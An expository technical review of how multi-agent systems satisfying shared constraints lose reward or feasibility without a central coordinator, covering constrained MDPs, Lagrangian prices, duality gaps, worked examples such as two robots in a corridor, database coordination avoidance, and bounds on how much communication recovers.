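# What Constraint Satisfaction Multi-Agent Systems Lose Without a Central Coordinator

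## Central coordination, constraints and how the loss is measured

A multi-agent system is a group of programs or robots, called agents, that act in the same environment. Examples include the thermostats in a block of flats, the robots in a warehouse, and several language models working on one piece of software. The agents often have to respect limits that none of them controls alone. The thermostats together must not draw more power than the building's supply can carry, and two robots must not occupy the same spot. These limits are called constraints, and joint behaviour that satisfies all of them is called feasible.

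The obvious way to keep agents within a shared limit is to use a central coordinator. This is any single component that receives information from all the agents and uses it to train them, direct them or check what they do. But a coordinator may not exist or may cost too much to install, and it has to exchange messages with every agent all the time, which makes it a bottleneck and a target for attack. It also has to choose among joint actions whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions. A team without a coordinator can lose reward, constraint satisfaction or both, and the two losses need separate measurements.

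### The price of a limit

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, and a reward function. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward,

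R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second number at each step, the cost, and sets a limit d on its expected total C(π), which is summed in the same way as the reward. The problem is then to maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces this formulation to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman and treats it as the standard one for safe reinforcement learning.

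A small example in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) shows why the constraint must be explicit. An agent must cross a grid by one of two bridges. It receives 10 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. The short route uses an unsafe bridge and the safe bridge requires a detour, so an agent that considers only reward takes the unsafe one. The constraint requires the agent to stay off that bridge with 99% probability, and obeying it lowers the agent's reward.

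Most learning methods handle the constraint by putting a price on it. The price is the Lagrange multiplier, written λ. The agent trains on an adjusted reward, r − λc, in which every unit of cost c takes λ off the reward. After each round of training the price changes according to

λ ← max(0, λ + β(C(π) − d)),

where β is a small step size. Suppose the limit is 100, the current policy costs 120 and β is 0.01. Then λ rises by 0.2 and costly actions become less attractive. If the next policy costs 90, λ falls by 0.1. It never drops below zero, since a negative price would pay the agent for running up costs.

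For a single agent, Paternain's group proved that finding the right penalty weight solves the constrained problem exactly, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy meets the limit with room to spare. A small error remains when neural networks replace arbitrary policies. The proof relies on a single agent always being able to combine two policies into a third, whose expected reward and expected constraint value are both averages of theirs, weighted in the same proportion, which can be chosen freely. A team may not always be able to do this.

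The guarantee applies to the end of learning. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that during learning, an agent may break the limit if λ is still too small, or learn too slowly if λ starts too high.

### From one agent to a team

With several agents, the next state, the reward and the cost all depend on the joint action, meaning what everyone does at that step. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a recent method for splitting a joint limit among agents, uses a typical formulation: one reward shared by the team, one cost function for the joint action, and one budget d per episode, an episode being a single run of the task from start to finish. The joint policy is a product policy,

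π(a | o) = π₁(a₁ | o₁) × π₂(a₂ | o₂) × … × π_N(a_N | o_N),

so each agent i picks its action aᵢ from its own observation oᵢ, and any randomness in its choice is independent of the randomness in the others'.

Some researchers instead give each agent its own cost and limit. Amato's textbook-length survey, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reports an objection from Aydeniz and colleagues (2025) that safety in a cooperative task is usually a property of the team.

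Setting the price now requires computing C(π) for the whole team. Suppose three buildings share a 100-kilowatt connection and each draws 40 kilowatts. The total is 120, so the price should rise. But if each building's controller can measure only that building's use, it detects no violation and leaves its price at zero. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general problem that agents each optimizing their own Lagrangian (reward minus priced cost) may collectively violate the global constraint. Sending every building the total would fix this particular failure, so any comparison has to state whether the supposedly independent agents receive that information.

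### Four regimes

Researchers arrange the learning and the acting of a team in four main ways, which differ in who sees what and when.

| Regime | What is visible in training | What is visible in action |
|---|---|---|
| One joint controller | One learner sees all observations, actions and rewards | The controller sees all observations and picks every action |
| Centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) | A central learner sees everything, sometimes including parts of the state hidden from the agents | Each agent sees only its own observations |
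| Networked decentralized training | Each agent sees its own data and messages from its neighbours | Each agent sees its own observations and, in some designs, messages |
| Independent learning | Each agent sees its own observations and actions, plus the team's reward | Each agent sees only its own observations |

In independent learning, each agent treats the others as part of the environment. This environment keeps changing because the other agents are also learning.

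CTDE is the most common regime, but its name misleads newcomers. The coordinator exists only during training, typically inside a simulator, and is absent when the agents act. Drones trained this way may behave very well, but no coordinator is there to intervene when two of them head for the same gap. Systems can therefore differ both in whether a coordinator took part in training and in whether one is present while the agents act. A joint controller has a coordinator at both stages and independent learning has one at neither, so comparing them changes two things at once. Comparing a joint controller with CTDE isolates the loss at run time, and comparing CTDE with independent learning isolates the loss in training.

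Run-time coordination can, in principle, greatly enlarge the set of policies available to a team. Amato counts the policies for four agents, each with four actions and five possible observations, over ten steps. The number of decentralized joint policies has about 23.5 million digits, while the number of centralized ones has about 2 × 10²⁸ digits. Nearly all the behaviour open to a joint controller is therefore unavailable to agents that see only their own observations. The count includes every possible policy, however, and many of the extra ones are useless. The difference also depends on what the agents cannot see. If every agent sees the full state and only reward matters, each can carry out its own part of the joint plan.

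Communication can also make decentralized control equivalent to central control. If messages are instant and noiseless and use no resources, the agents do best to share every observation at every step, and the team effectively becomes a joint controller. In practice, the two differ because messages are slow, use resources, and are partial or missing.

Labels in the literature can mislead and need checking case by case. Amato knows of no formal definition of CTDE, and he takes it to cover any method that uses information or coordination during learning that the agents will lack when they act. Under that reading, parameter sharing, in which all agents train one common neural network, is centralized training, even when the method has "independent" in its name. The Multi-Agent Transformer needs a coordinator or communication at run time, because each agent chooses its action using the other agents'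 observations and the actions already picked, yet papers often describe it as a CTDE method.

The term "decentralized" is just as unreliable. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, introduced the main form of networked training. Each agent keeps its own estimate of how valuable the team's situation is and repeatedly mixes it with its neighbours' estimates, so information about rewards spreads without a central component. Only the rewards are private, because the model lets every agent see the global state and everyone's actions, which is a strong assumption for a system with no coordinator. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, use "decentralized" only for agents that do not communicate and "distributed" for agents that do, but they acknowledge that the field has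 no consensus on either term.

Teams of language-model agents fit the same scheme, except that the question about training does not apply. In well-known systems such as AutoGen and MetaGPT, the agents are pretrained models that do not learn together, and a person has fixed how they interact. The remaining question is whether some component, often an orchestrator agent that hands out the work and checks the results, oversees the team as it runs.

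### Kinds of limit

A local constraint, such as a robot staying clear of a wall, is one that an agent can check from its own state. A coupled constraint depends on what several agents do together. The standard example is robots keeping a minimum distance from each other.

Some coupled constraints are easier to split into local constraints than others. A power limit applies to a sum, so a designer can split it by giving each agent a quota. But quotas can waste capacity. If two buildings share 100 kilowatts equally and one needs 70 while the other needs 20, the first has to cut back to 50 even though their total demand is only 90. Quotas don't work for collisions, which depend on two positions jointly. Kushwaha and colleagues say that designing local costs that provably add up to global safety is a hard open problem.

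Constraints also differ in when they must hold. An average constraint, such as the monthly allowance on a data plan, limits a long-run or expected total and allows momentary violations. A per-step constraint, such as the maximum torque of a robot's motor, must hold at every moment, because exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. A load that alternates between 80 and 120 kilowatts satisfies an average limit of 100 kilowatts but breaks a per-step limit of 100 kilowatts half the time.

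A limit on expected cost also allows individual episodes to exceed it. If half of all episodes have a cost of 0 and the other half have a cost of 20, the expected cost is 10, which satisfies a limit of 10 even though half the episodes reach double that limit.

The price mechanism suits average constraints, since λ responds to totals. For per-step constraints, designers usually add a device outside the learned policy, such as a shield, which blocks or corrects unsafe actions. The labels are unreliable here too. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) lists a widely used algorithm, Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimization, under per-step safety, but Amato and Kushwaha's group both describe it as bounding each agent's expected total cost. The confusion may have arisen because the algorithm's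 guarantee holds at every iteration of training, which is different from holding at every step of operation.

### Measuring the loss

The cost of decentralization is the difference in reward or in constraint violation between a decentralized method and a centralized one that is otherwise the same. Four quantities capture most of it:

- The reward gap is the centralized method's expected reward minus the decentralized method's.
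- The size of violation is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, or zero if it does not.
- The rate of violation is the share of steps or episodes in which the limit fails.
- The share of feasible runs is the fraction of complete training runs, each from a different random start, that end in a policy satisfying every constraint.

The last one matters because learning is erratic. The average over ten runs can be well below the limit even when three of them exceed it.

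No single quantity is enough to measure the loss, and reward is the most misleading. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a group of car chargers shares a connection limited to 100 kilowatts at each step. The reward is minus the electricity bill, so higher (closer to zero) is better.

| Method | Reward | Highest load in a typical run (kW) | Hours above limit | Feasible runs | Cars charged |
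|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | −50 | 98 | 0% | 10 of 10 | 97% |
| Decentralized A | −40 | 140 | 12% | 0 of 10 | 97% |
| Decentralized B | −12 | 30 | 0% | 10 of 10 | 20% |
| Decentralized C | −54 | 99 | 1% | 8 of 10 | 95% |

On reward alone, B ranks first and A second, so removing the coordinator looks like an improvement. A saves money by charging every car in the cheapest hours, which overloads the connection. B always stays within the limit because it charges hardly any cars. It would still look best to someone who checked both reward and constraint, because the reward does not count uncharged cars. Only C gives a reward gap worth quoting. Its bill is 4 (8%) higher than with the coordinator, and it fails to stay feasible in two runs out of ten.

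Garg and colleagues distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. Like B, a system that stands still can satisfy the first kind while failing the second. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues found a similar result in a simulated power grid, where agents without communication met the capacity limit only by postponing demand indefinitely. A reward gap between two methods is informative when both satisfy the constraints and finish the task. Otherwise, the result to report is the constraint violation or the unfinished work.

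The centralized version in the comparison has to match in everything else: the same task, the same amount of experience, networks of similar size and equal tuning effort. Published comparisons often don't meet this standard. For example, independent PPO, a popular baseline for learning without a coordinator, usually shares parameters across agents. Comparing it with a method that has a central critic (a network that scores the whole team's behaviour during training) therefore compares two forms of centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE), and will tend to understate the value of centralized training.

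Weak reporting also makes the loss harder to measure. Amato cites a meta-analysis by Gorsane and colleagues (2022) of 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning. Most tested in a single environment, and a third gave no measure of uncertainty. Results for the same algorithm on the same StarCraft maps, a common test bed, differed substantially between papers. If the centralized score comes from one paper and the decentralized score from another, the gap may therefore be due more to differences in set-up than to the coordinator.

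## Theory: constraints that independently acting agents cannot keep

Penalizing constraint violations works for a single agent because it can always mix two policies, but a team whose members act independently can't always mix them. Under some constraints, the team must then give up reward or violate the constraint, however well it was trained, as a very small example can show.

### Go or wait

Two delivery robots, A and B, share a corridor that has room for only one. At every step, each robot chooses "go" or "wait". Each must go at least half the time or its deliveries fall behind, and if both go at once, they collide. Suppose A goes with probability p and B with probability q, and each robot uses its own random number generator. They then collide with probability pq, which is at least ¼ because p and q are both at least ½.

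Now give the robots one coin that both can see. On heads A goes and B waits, and on tails they do the reverse.

| What happens in a step | Two separate coins | One shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| Both go and collide | 25% | 0% |
| Only A goes | 25% | 50% |
| Only B goes | 25% | 50% |
| Neither goes | 25% | 0% |

In both columns, each robot goes half the time, at random, so someone watching only one robot could not tell the columns apart. The columns differ only in the correlation between the robots' choices. A shared clock can also coordinate the robots, without randomness, if A goes on the even steps and B on the odd ones.

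Adding robots does not solve the problem. If N robots each need 1/N of the steps and choose independently, the chance that two or more go at once is 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ⁻¹. That is 25% for two robots and about 26% for ten, and it hardly changes after that. A shared timetable reduces the chance to zero for any N.

How the designer writes the problem determines whether the loss appears as lost reward or as a broken constraint. If collisions only lower the reward, the robots collide in a quarter of all steps and lose reward each time. If the designer caps collisions at 10% of steps, no pair of fixed probabilities is feasible. If collisions must never happen, pq has to be zero, so one of the robots can never go.

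The same arithmetic shows why average constraints differ from per-step ones. If two 60-kilowatt car chargers share a connection and run with probabilities p and q, their average total draw is 60p + 60q kilowatts. This doesn't depend on correlation, so independent chargers can meet a limit on the average as well as coordinated ones can. But if the connection fails whenever the load passes 100 kilowatts, the chargers must never run together, which is the same kind of constraint the robots faced in the corridor.

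Centralized training does not help here. A central trainer can see everything, but it produces only a pair of policies, which in this task amounts to the two numbers p and q. The trainer can find the best pair, but even with that pair the robots collide a quarter of the time. To remove the loss, the robots need something that both can observe while they act.

That something can be much simpler than a coordinator. It can be a clock, which carries no information about either robot. The robots can also use their own past actions, if each can see what the other did at the previous step. They toss separate coins until exactly one of them goes, which takes two steps on average, and then swap roles at every step, so their long-run collision rate is zero.

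### A quadratic condition

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this difficulty does to learning methods in general. In their model every agent sees the full state, and the agents can exchange messages over a network while they learn. Each then picks its action from its own policy, independently of the others. The team maximizes an expected total reward, and each of several safety scores must reach a minimum expected total. (A minimum on safety is the same thing as a maximum on cost, with the sign reversed.)

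Their first step is to stop describing behaviour by its policy and to describe it by its occupation measure,

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γP(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ²P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …].

This is the discounted share of time that the team spends in state s taking joint action a. The problem looks much simpler when written in terms of these shares, because the expected total reward and every safety total become weighted sums of them. The shares must also satisfy linear conditions. They must be non-negative and add up to one, and the time spent in each state must match the rate at which the team starts or arrives there.

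With a single agent, the problem is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time (the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). Any blend of two valid sets of shares is also valid, and the single-agent guarantee relies on this property.

A team of independent agents has to satisfy one more condition. For two agents it reads

ν(s, a₁, a₂) × ν(s) = ν(s, a₁) × ν(s, a₂),

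where ν(s) is the total share of time in state s, and ν(s, a₁) is the share in which agent 1 takes action a₁ there, whatever agent 2 does. This is the textbook condition for two random choices to be independent. Chen and colleagues prove that an occupation measure comes from a product policy exactly when it satisfies this condition in every state, for every joint action and every agent.

The condition multiplies unknowns by each other, so it is quadratic, and blending no longer works. In the corridor it comes down to

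(both go) × (neither goes) = (only A goes) × (only B goes).

The policy "A always goes and B always waits" satisfies the condition, with zero on both sides, and so does the reverse. An equal blend of the two is the shared coin, which fails the condition because it has 0 on the left and ½ × ½ on the right. A blend of two product policies is therefore not always a product policy. Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for problems with this mixture of linear and quadratic conditions, and they cite an argument that the problem is probably NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution.

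This difficulty arises only with both several agents and a constraint. A team without constraints avoids it, though for a different reason than a single agent does. When only reward matters, some deterministic policy is always optimal, because each state has a best joint action and each agent can play its part in it. Every deterministic policy is a product policy, since no agent randomizes and there is nothing to correlate. With constraints, the best way to meet a limit is often to mix two behaviours in the right proportion.

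### What prices cannot find

Methods that put a price on the constraint are called primal-dual methods, and they rest on an exchange of order. Write L(π, λ) for the team's reward plus, for each safety score, its price times the amount by which the score exceeds its minimum. If the team chooses its policy first and the prices then do their worst, the team ends up with the best reward available to any policy that meets the limits. If the prices come first and the team responds, it ends up with at least as much. The difference is the duality gap,

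Δ = min over λ of max over π of L(π, λ) − max over π of min over λ of L(π, λ).

Strong duality means that Δ is zero. The right prices then lead to the value of the constrained problem.

Chen and colleagues show that Δ can be positive for a team. Once the Lagrange multipliers are fixed, the team faces an unconstrained problem, which has a deterministic solution, so restricting the team to product policies does not change the first term. A joint controller is in effect a single agent, so strong duality holds for it. The first term therefore equals the best reward a joint controller could earn within the limits, and the second is the best that independent agents could earn within them. In this setting, the duality gap is the reward lost by decentralizing at run time.

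Their example has two agents, one state and two actions, 0 and 1. The team earns 1 at each step in which the actions match. The first safety score is 1 when both choose 0, the second is 1 when both choose 1, and all other scores are zero. The discount factor is ½, so a score of 1 at every step adds up to 2. Each safety total must reach 1/8. If the agents choose 0 with probabilities p and q, the problem is to maximize

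2pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q), subject to 2pq ≥ 1/8 and 2(1 − p)(1 − q) ≥ 1/8.

Independent agents do best at p = q = ¼ or p = q = ¾, where they earn 5/4. A joint controller earns the full 2 by always matching the two actions and choosing 0 on a random tenth of the steps, for example. The gap of ¾ is more than a third of the achievable reward.

The example also shows how a price-based learner fails. The prices that solve the dual problem are both zero, since a joint controller can meet both limits without losing any reward. At any prices, the team's best response is for both agents to always choose 0 or for both to always choose 1, and either choice leaves one safety total at zero. In the simulation, the learner kept switching between the two and never produced a feasible policy. If the agents drew one training round together and played the policies from that round, they would earn 2 and meet both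 limits comfortably. If each agent drew its own round, they would match only half the time and earn 1.

The figure of ¾ depends on an assumption that often doesn't hold in real systems, that the agents see the state but not the time. With a shared step counter, both agents could choose 0 at the fourth step and 1 at every other step. The fourth step has a discounted weight of exactly 1/8, so they would earn 2 within the limits, which closes the gap. But a counter doesn't help when the agents meet only once, because it shows the same number in every run.

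Chen and colleagues then reanalysed the standard primal-dual method, accounting for the gap. After T rounds of training, the shortfall in reward is at most proportional to 1/√T. The violations, each weighted by the largest Lagrange multiplier the method allows for that constraint, add up to at most a similar term plus 2Δ. More training reduces the first term but not the 2Δ. Earlier analyses had shown only that the method converges to a point where its gradient vanishes, which does not establish whether the limits hold there.

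The example violates the bound as stated, so the constant 2Δ should not be taken literally. If both agents choose 0 half the time, each safety total is ½, which leaves a slack of 3/8, and the formula then sets the highest allowed price at about 14.7. Every policy the learner produces violates one limit by 1/8, so the weighted violation stays at about 1.8 however long training lasts, above 2Δ, which is 1.5. The error seems to be in a step of the proof that picks new comparison prices every round, although an earlier step needs them to be fixed. The qualitative conclusion still holds, because the violation in the example never goes away.

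The gap also appears outside fully cooperative teams. Chen and colleagues credit Alatur and colleagues (2023) with a similar result for constrained Markov potential games, in which agents have their own rewards. Neural networks add a separate error. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) bounds the approximation error of the team's policy by the sum of the individual agents' errors, so the bound loosens as the team grows.

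### Learning without prices

A learner can do without Lagrange multipliers if they cause trouble. In each round, the decentralized primal method that Chen and colleagues propose checks the safety scores in random order and stops at the first one that falls short by more than a set tolerance. All agents then adjust their policies to raise that score, or to raise the reward if none does. Each agent multiplies the probability of each of its actions by exp(α × the estimated value of that action), where α is a small step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Since each agent updates only its own policy, the team's joint policy remains a product policy.

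This method has no duality gap, but it implicitly treats the advantage of a joint action (the amount by which it beats the policy's average behaviour) as the sum of the agents' separate advantages. Let ζ be the largest possible error in this assumption. The guarantee bounds both the reward shortfall and the constraint violation by a term that shrinks with training plus a multiple of ζ/(1 − γ)², which does not shrink.

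The size of ζ depends on the constraint. The two chargers' total draw at a given step is a sum, so ζ is zero for a single step. For a collision, the error is (a − p)(b − q), where a and b are 1 for "go" and 0 for "wait". This can be as large as 1, the full size of the cost being measured. The guarantee is therefore strong for limits on averages of sums, where independence does little harm anyway, and weak for collisions.

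In the example with the gap of ¾, the primal method does better than using prices. From suitable starting points it approaches p = q = ¼, and in simulation its policies were feasible after about 2,500 rounds. It still earns only about 5/4, because independent agents cannot earn more in that task under any method.

A second example reverses the result. The agents earn 1 when both choose 0, the safety score is 1 whenever they match, and its total must reach 1.8 out of a possible 2. Both agents choosing 0 is optimal and perfectly safe, and the primal-dual method finds this solution in one round. The primal method fails from any start with p + q = 1, because each agent adjusts to what the other is doing now and the safety total never rises above 1. These starts include p = q = ½, where agents with no initial preference begin. The proof assumes exact estimates, and noise in real estimates would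 probably push the agents off this line. Chen and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better.

### Which policies keep strong duality

Nouman Khan and Vijay Subramanian's *A Strong Duality Result for Cooperative Decentralized Constrained POMDPs*, presented in December 2023, seems at first to show the opposite. It establishes strong duality for constrained teams in a harder setting, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), where agents get only incomplete observations of the state. Here, different agents can also observe different things. The theorem covers finitely many actions, countably many observations and bounded constraint costs.

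The two results are compatible because they allow different policies. Khan and Subramanian let the agents jointly pick one complete set of individual policies at random before the first step, after which each agent follows its own. The team can always blend two such draws by tossing one more shared coin, so the blending argument works again. Chen and colleagues exclude the shared draw. The corridor example covers both settings, Khan and Subramanian's when the robots share a coin and Chen's when they use separate coins.

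An earlier preprint, Khan and Subramanian's *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023), had stated the theorem for agents with no common randomness, but it is false in that generality. Suppose the two robots meet only once, and each must go with probability at least ½. If they choose independently, they collide with probability at least ¼. With a penalty of ½ for each robot that waits, the collision probability plus the expected penalties is lowest when one robot goes and the other waits. The dual value is therefore zero collisions, and the duality gap is ¼. The preprint also bases a method for centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) on the theorem, so the method lacks the guarantee whenever the trained agents randomize separately.

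Khan and Subramanian (2025) later showed, in *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*, that agents that randomize independently may face a duality gap, and that drawing their policies at random beforehand does not help if each agent draws alone. Drawing the policies jointly, once at the start, is strictly more powerful in general. When the number of possible observations is finite, joint draws achieve exactly the same expected totals as a virtual coordinator that sees only the information all the agents share and tells each one, at every step, how to turn its private observations into an action. One agent can make the joint draw and send the result to the others, so the draw needs no central component.

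However, if the robots toss their shared coin only once, before the first step, one of them goes at every step and the other never goes. Across many runs, each robot goes half the time and the constraint on the expected total holds, but in each run one robot delivers nothing. If a central trainer tossed the coin at the end of training and installed the result, the outcome would be worse, because the same robot would wait in every run. To meet a requirement within each run, the robots need a signal that keeps changing while they act.

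### When agents see different things

A shared coin lets robots correlate their actions, but it gives neither robot the other's private information. Suppose that at each step each robot independently has an urgent parcel with probability ½, that only the robot itself knows whether it does, and that collisions must never happen. A joint controller can get an urgent parcel through whenever there is one, which is ¾ of the time. Robots with only a shared coin can do so at most ½ of the time. If both robots sometimes entered the corridor on the same coin result, they would eventually collide, so each result must reserve the corridor for one robot, and that robot has an urgent parcel only half the time. A one-bit message from A, saying whether its parcel is urgent, restores the full ¾.

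The best policy is easy to find in that example, but not in general. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) studies teams whose members have different partial observations, a shared reward and a fixed number of steps. It proves that deciding whether such a team can reach a given expected reward is NEXP-complete, even for two agents and without any constraint. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP, and the best algorithms probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

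The problem is hard because an agent's policy must specify an action for every history of observations it might have, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. What agent A should do after one history depends on what agent B would do after every history B might have had by then, so no one can work out the two policies separately.

The result applies to a planner that has a complete model of the task and computes all the policies in advance. This is the most favourable form of centralized training, so a coordinator that exists only during training does not remove the difficulty. However, the result concerns the worst case and the computation needed to find the best policy, not how much reward a real team loses. Many practical tasks have structure that makes good policies much easier to find.

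Free communication makes the problem easier to solve because it turns the team into a joint controller. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) shows that if the combined observations reveal the state, the problem drops from NEXP-complete to solvable in polynomial time. If they do not, it becomes PSPACE-complete, which is still hard but no harder than planning for one agent with incomplete observations. These results count the exponentially large table of joint actions as part of the problem's size. Agents can also use free messages to share the result of a coin toss, which removes the loss from missing correlation. How quickly the loss shrinks when messages are not free is a separate theoretical question.

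### Rules that survive without coordination

All these results allow randomness and concern expected totals. For rules that must hold at every moment, the clearest theorem comes from database research. Large databases keep copies on several servers, and ideally each server accepts changes without first checking with the others. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) asked in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems* which rules can still hold when the servers later merge their changes.

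Bailis and colleagues define a property called invariant confluence. Two servers start from the same state, which obeys a rule, and separately apply changes that keep their own copies within the rule. If merging the copies always produces a state that obeys the rule, whatever the starting state, the combination of rule and changes is invariant confluent. They proved that servers can keep the rule without coordinating, while still answering every request and ending up with the same data, if and only if this property holds.

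Servers acting independently can keep the rule "every order belongs to an existing customer" if they only ever add orders and customers, because each new order has a valid customer and merging two servers' lists never removes one. They cannot keep the rule "no account balance falls below zero" if withdrawals are allowed. If an account holds 100 and two branches each pay out 60, each branch's copy shows a valid balance of 40, but the merged balance is −20. Deposits alone would not break this rule, so whether independent agents can keep a constraint depends on both the constraint and the changes they are allowed to make.

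The corridor rule fails in the same way as the bank account rule. When the corridor is empty, either A or B may enter, but they break the rule if both do. Agents acting independently can also break a cap on total power if they can increase their consumption, but not if they can only reduce it. A design can therefore let every device switch off at will and require coordination only for switching on. Another solution is to divide the account in advance, giving each branch 50 to pay out, but this wastes capacity just as power quotas do.

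In practice, a large share of rules can be kept without coordination between servers. Bailis and colleagues found this to be true of ten of the twelve consistency rules in TPC-C, a standard benchmark that imitates a wholesaler's order system. The other two require order numbers to run in sequence without gaps. By coordinating only where the rules required it, the researchers processed new orders on 200 servers about 25 times as fast as the best earlier result.

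The theorem is stricter than most agent teams need. It requires the constraint to hold under every possible sequence of changes, even unlikely ones, and assumes that the servers exchange no information before they merge. Robots that can see each other approaching in a corridor are already exchanging information. A team that can tolerate an occasional violation may also manage without coordination, even where the test fails.

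## Theory: how much of the loss communication can remove

If messages were free and instant, a team could act as a joint controller, but most real agents can reach only a few neighbours, and each message takes time. The two main alternatives are to exchange detailed information with nearby agents only, or to exchange a single number, the Lagrange multiplier of the shared constraint, until the whole network agrees on it. In both cases each agent still randomizes independently, so the duality gap can remain however well the network works.

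### Information from nearby agents

*Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies n agents on a network. Each agent has its own state, action and safety limit on its expected long-run behaviour. The limits are coupled because one agent's action can change another's state. To improve its policy, an agent therefore has to estimate how its actions affect every agent's rewards and constraints. On a large network, that would take data from every agent.

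Under their method, each agent uses only data from agents within κ links: their states, actions, prices and estimates of future reward. Its policy also depends only on those agents' states, so the communication has to continue after training. Ignoring everyone further away distorts the gradient, which is the direction in which the agent adjusts its policy. The error is at most

(1 + μ) × B × c₀ × φ₀^κ / (1 − γ),

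where μ is the highest price on any constraint, B limits how sharply the policy responds to its parameters, c₀ is a constant and φ₀ is a number between 0 and 1. After T rounds of training, at least one round has produced a policy and prices whose remaining error is of order T^(−2/3) + φ₀^(2κ). More training shrinks T^(−2/3), but only a larger κ shrinks φ₀^(2κ). The exponent is 2κ because this measure squares the gradient error.

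The value of φ₀ depends on how quickly influence fades with distance. Let Mᵢⱼ be the largest change that agent j can cause in the probabilities of agent i's next state, added up over all possible next states. It is at most 2. The theorem assumes that for some ω above zero, every agent i satisfies

sum over j of e^(ω·d(i, j)) × Mᵢⱼ ≤ χ, with χ < 2/γ,

where d(i, j) is the number of links between i and j. Then φ₀ = e^(−ω).

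The sum includes Mᵢᵢ, an agent's influence on its own next state. For a robot that always goes where it decides to go, Mᵢᵢ is 2, so the weighted influence of all the other agents together must stay below 2/γ − 2. This limit shrinks as the agents give more weight to the distant future, from 0.22 at γ = 0.9 to 0.02 at γ = 0.99.

Suppose the agents stand in a row, γ is 0.9, and each agent can shift at most 2.5% of the probability of a direct neighbour's next state, so that Mᵢⱼ is 0.05. The assumption then holds with φ₀ = ½, and each extra link halves the bound on the gradient error. But c₀ becomes large when χ is close to 2/γ, and with these numbers the bound at κ = 3 is still larger than the gradient itself can be. The bound is probably too loose, since one link worked about as well as three in a 20-agent simulation by Ying and colleagues.

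The assumption fails when influence does not fade with distance. If a long row of buildings shares one circuit breaker, an overload at one end cuts the power at the other. The factor e^(ω·d) then makes the sum grow exponentially with the length of the row. In a densely connected network, the assumption may hold but is of little use, because each agent can reach every other agent in two or three links.

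The result also covers only stationary points, where no small change in the policy raises the Lagrangian and no small change in the prices lowers it. Because prices are capped, a policy that breaks its limit can count as stationary when the price is at the cap. The result compares a policy only with others that have the same restricted view, not with a joint controller. Ying and colleagues bound the effect of that view separately, but only for cases where even a fully informed agent would largely ignore distant agents.

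### Agreement on a price

The method of Amaya-Corredor and colleagues needs far less communication. Each agent trains alone, with the price λ as an extra input, so that one policy covers a whole range of prices. Messages matter only while the agents act. Each agent i keeps its own copy of the price and updates it at every step:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + α(Vᵢ − c/N)).

Here Vᵢ is the agent's current consumption, c is the limit on the team's average total, N is the number of agents and α is a step size. The agent then performs ℓ consensus steps:

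λᵢ ← λᵢ − ε(λᵢ − the average of its neighbours' prices),

where ε sets how far it moves towards its neighbours.

The two buildings that share 100 kilowatts need 70 and 20. Without messages, the first building's price rises until it cuts back, because it needs 20 kilowatts more than its equal share. With messages, averaging the first building's price increase of 20α with the second's decrease of 30α lowers the common price, so neither building has to cut back.

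The theorem bounds the disagreement, meaning the length of the vector of differences between the agents' prices and the network's average price. Each price update adds at most ασ to it, where σ measures how far the agents' consumption values lie from their average. The consensus steps then leave a fraction ρ^ℓ, where ρ is the fraction that survives one step and is smaller in well-connected networks. The new disagreement is therefore at most ρ^ℓ × (old disagreement + ασ), which settles at

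δ = ρ^ℓ·α·σ / (1 − ρ^ℓ).

A corollary turns this into a bound on the constraint violation. In the long run,

average total ≤ c + L_V·√N·ρ^ℓ·α·σ / (1 − ρ^ℓ) + N·ε_approx.

L_V is the most that one agent's average consumption can change per unit change in price. Multiplying the length of the vector by √N gives an upper bound on the sum of the individual differences. The policy error ε_approx is the largest difference in average consumption or reward between a trained policy and the ideal one.

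For seven simulated buildings, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues measured an L_V of 8.44 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and used α = 0.01 with a limit of 47.14 kWh. The table leaves out the policy error and assumes σ = 5.

| ρ | Consensus steps per price update | Bound on violation (kWh) | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 10.0 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 1.6 | 3% |
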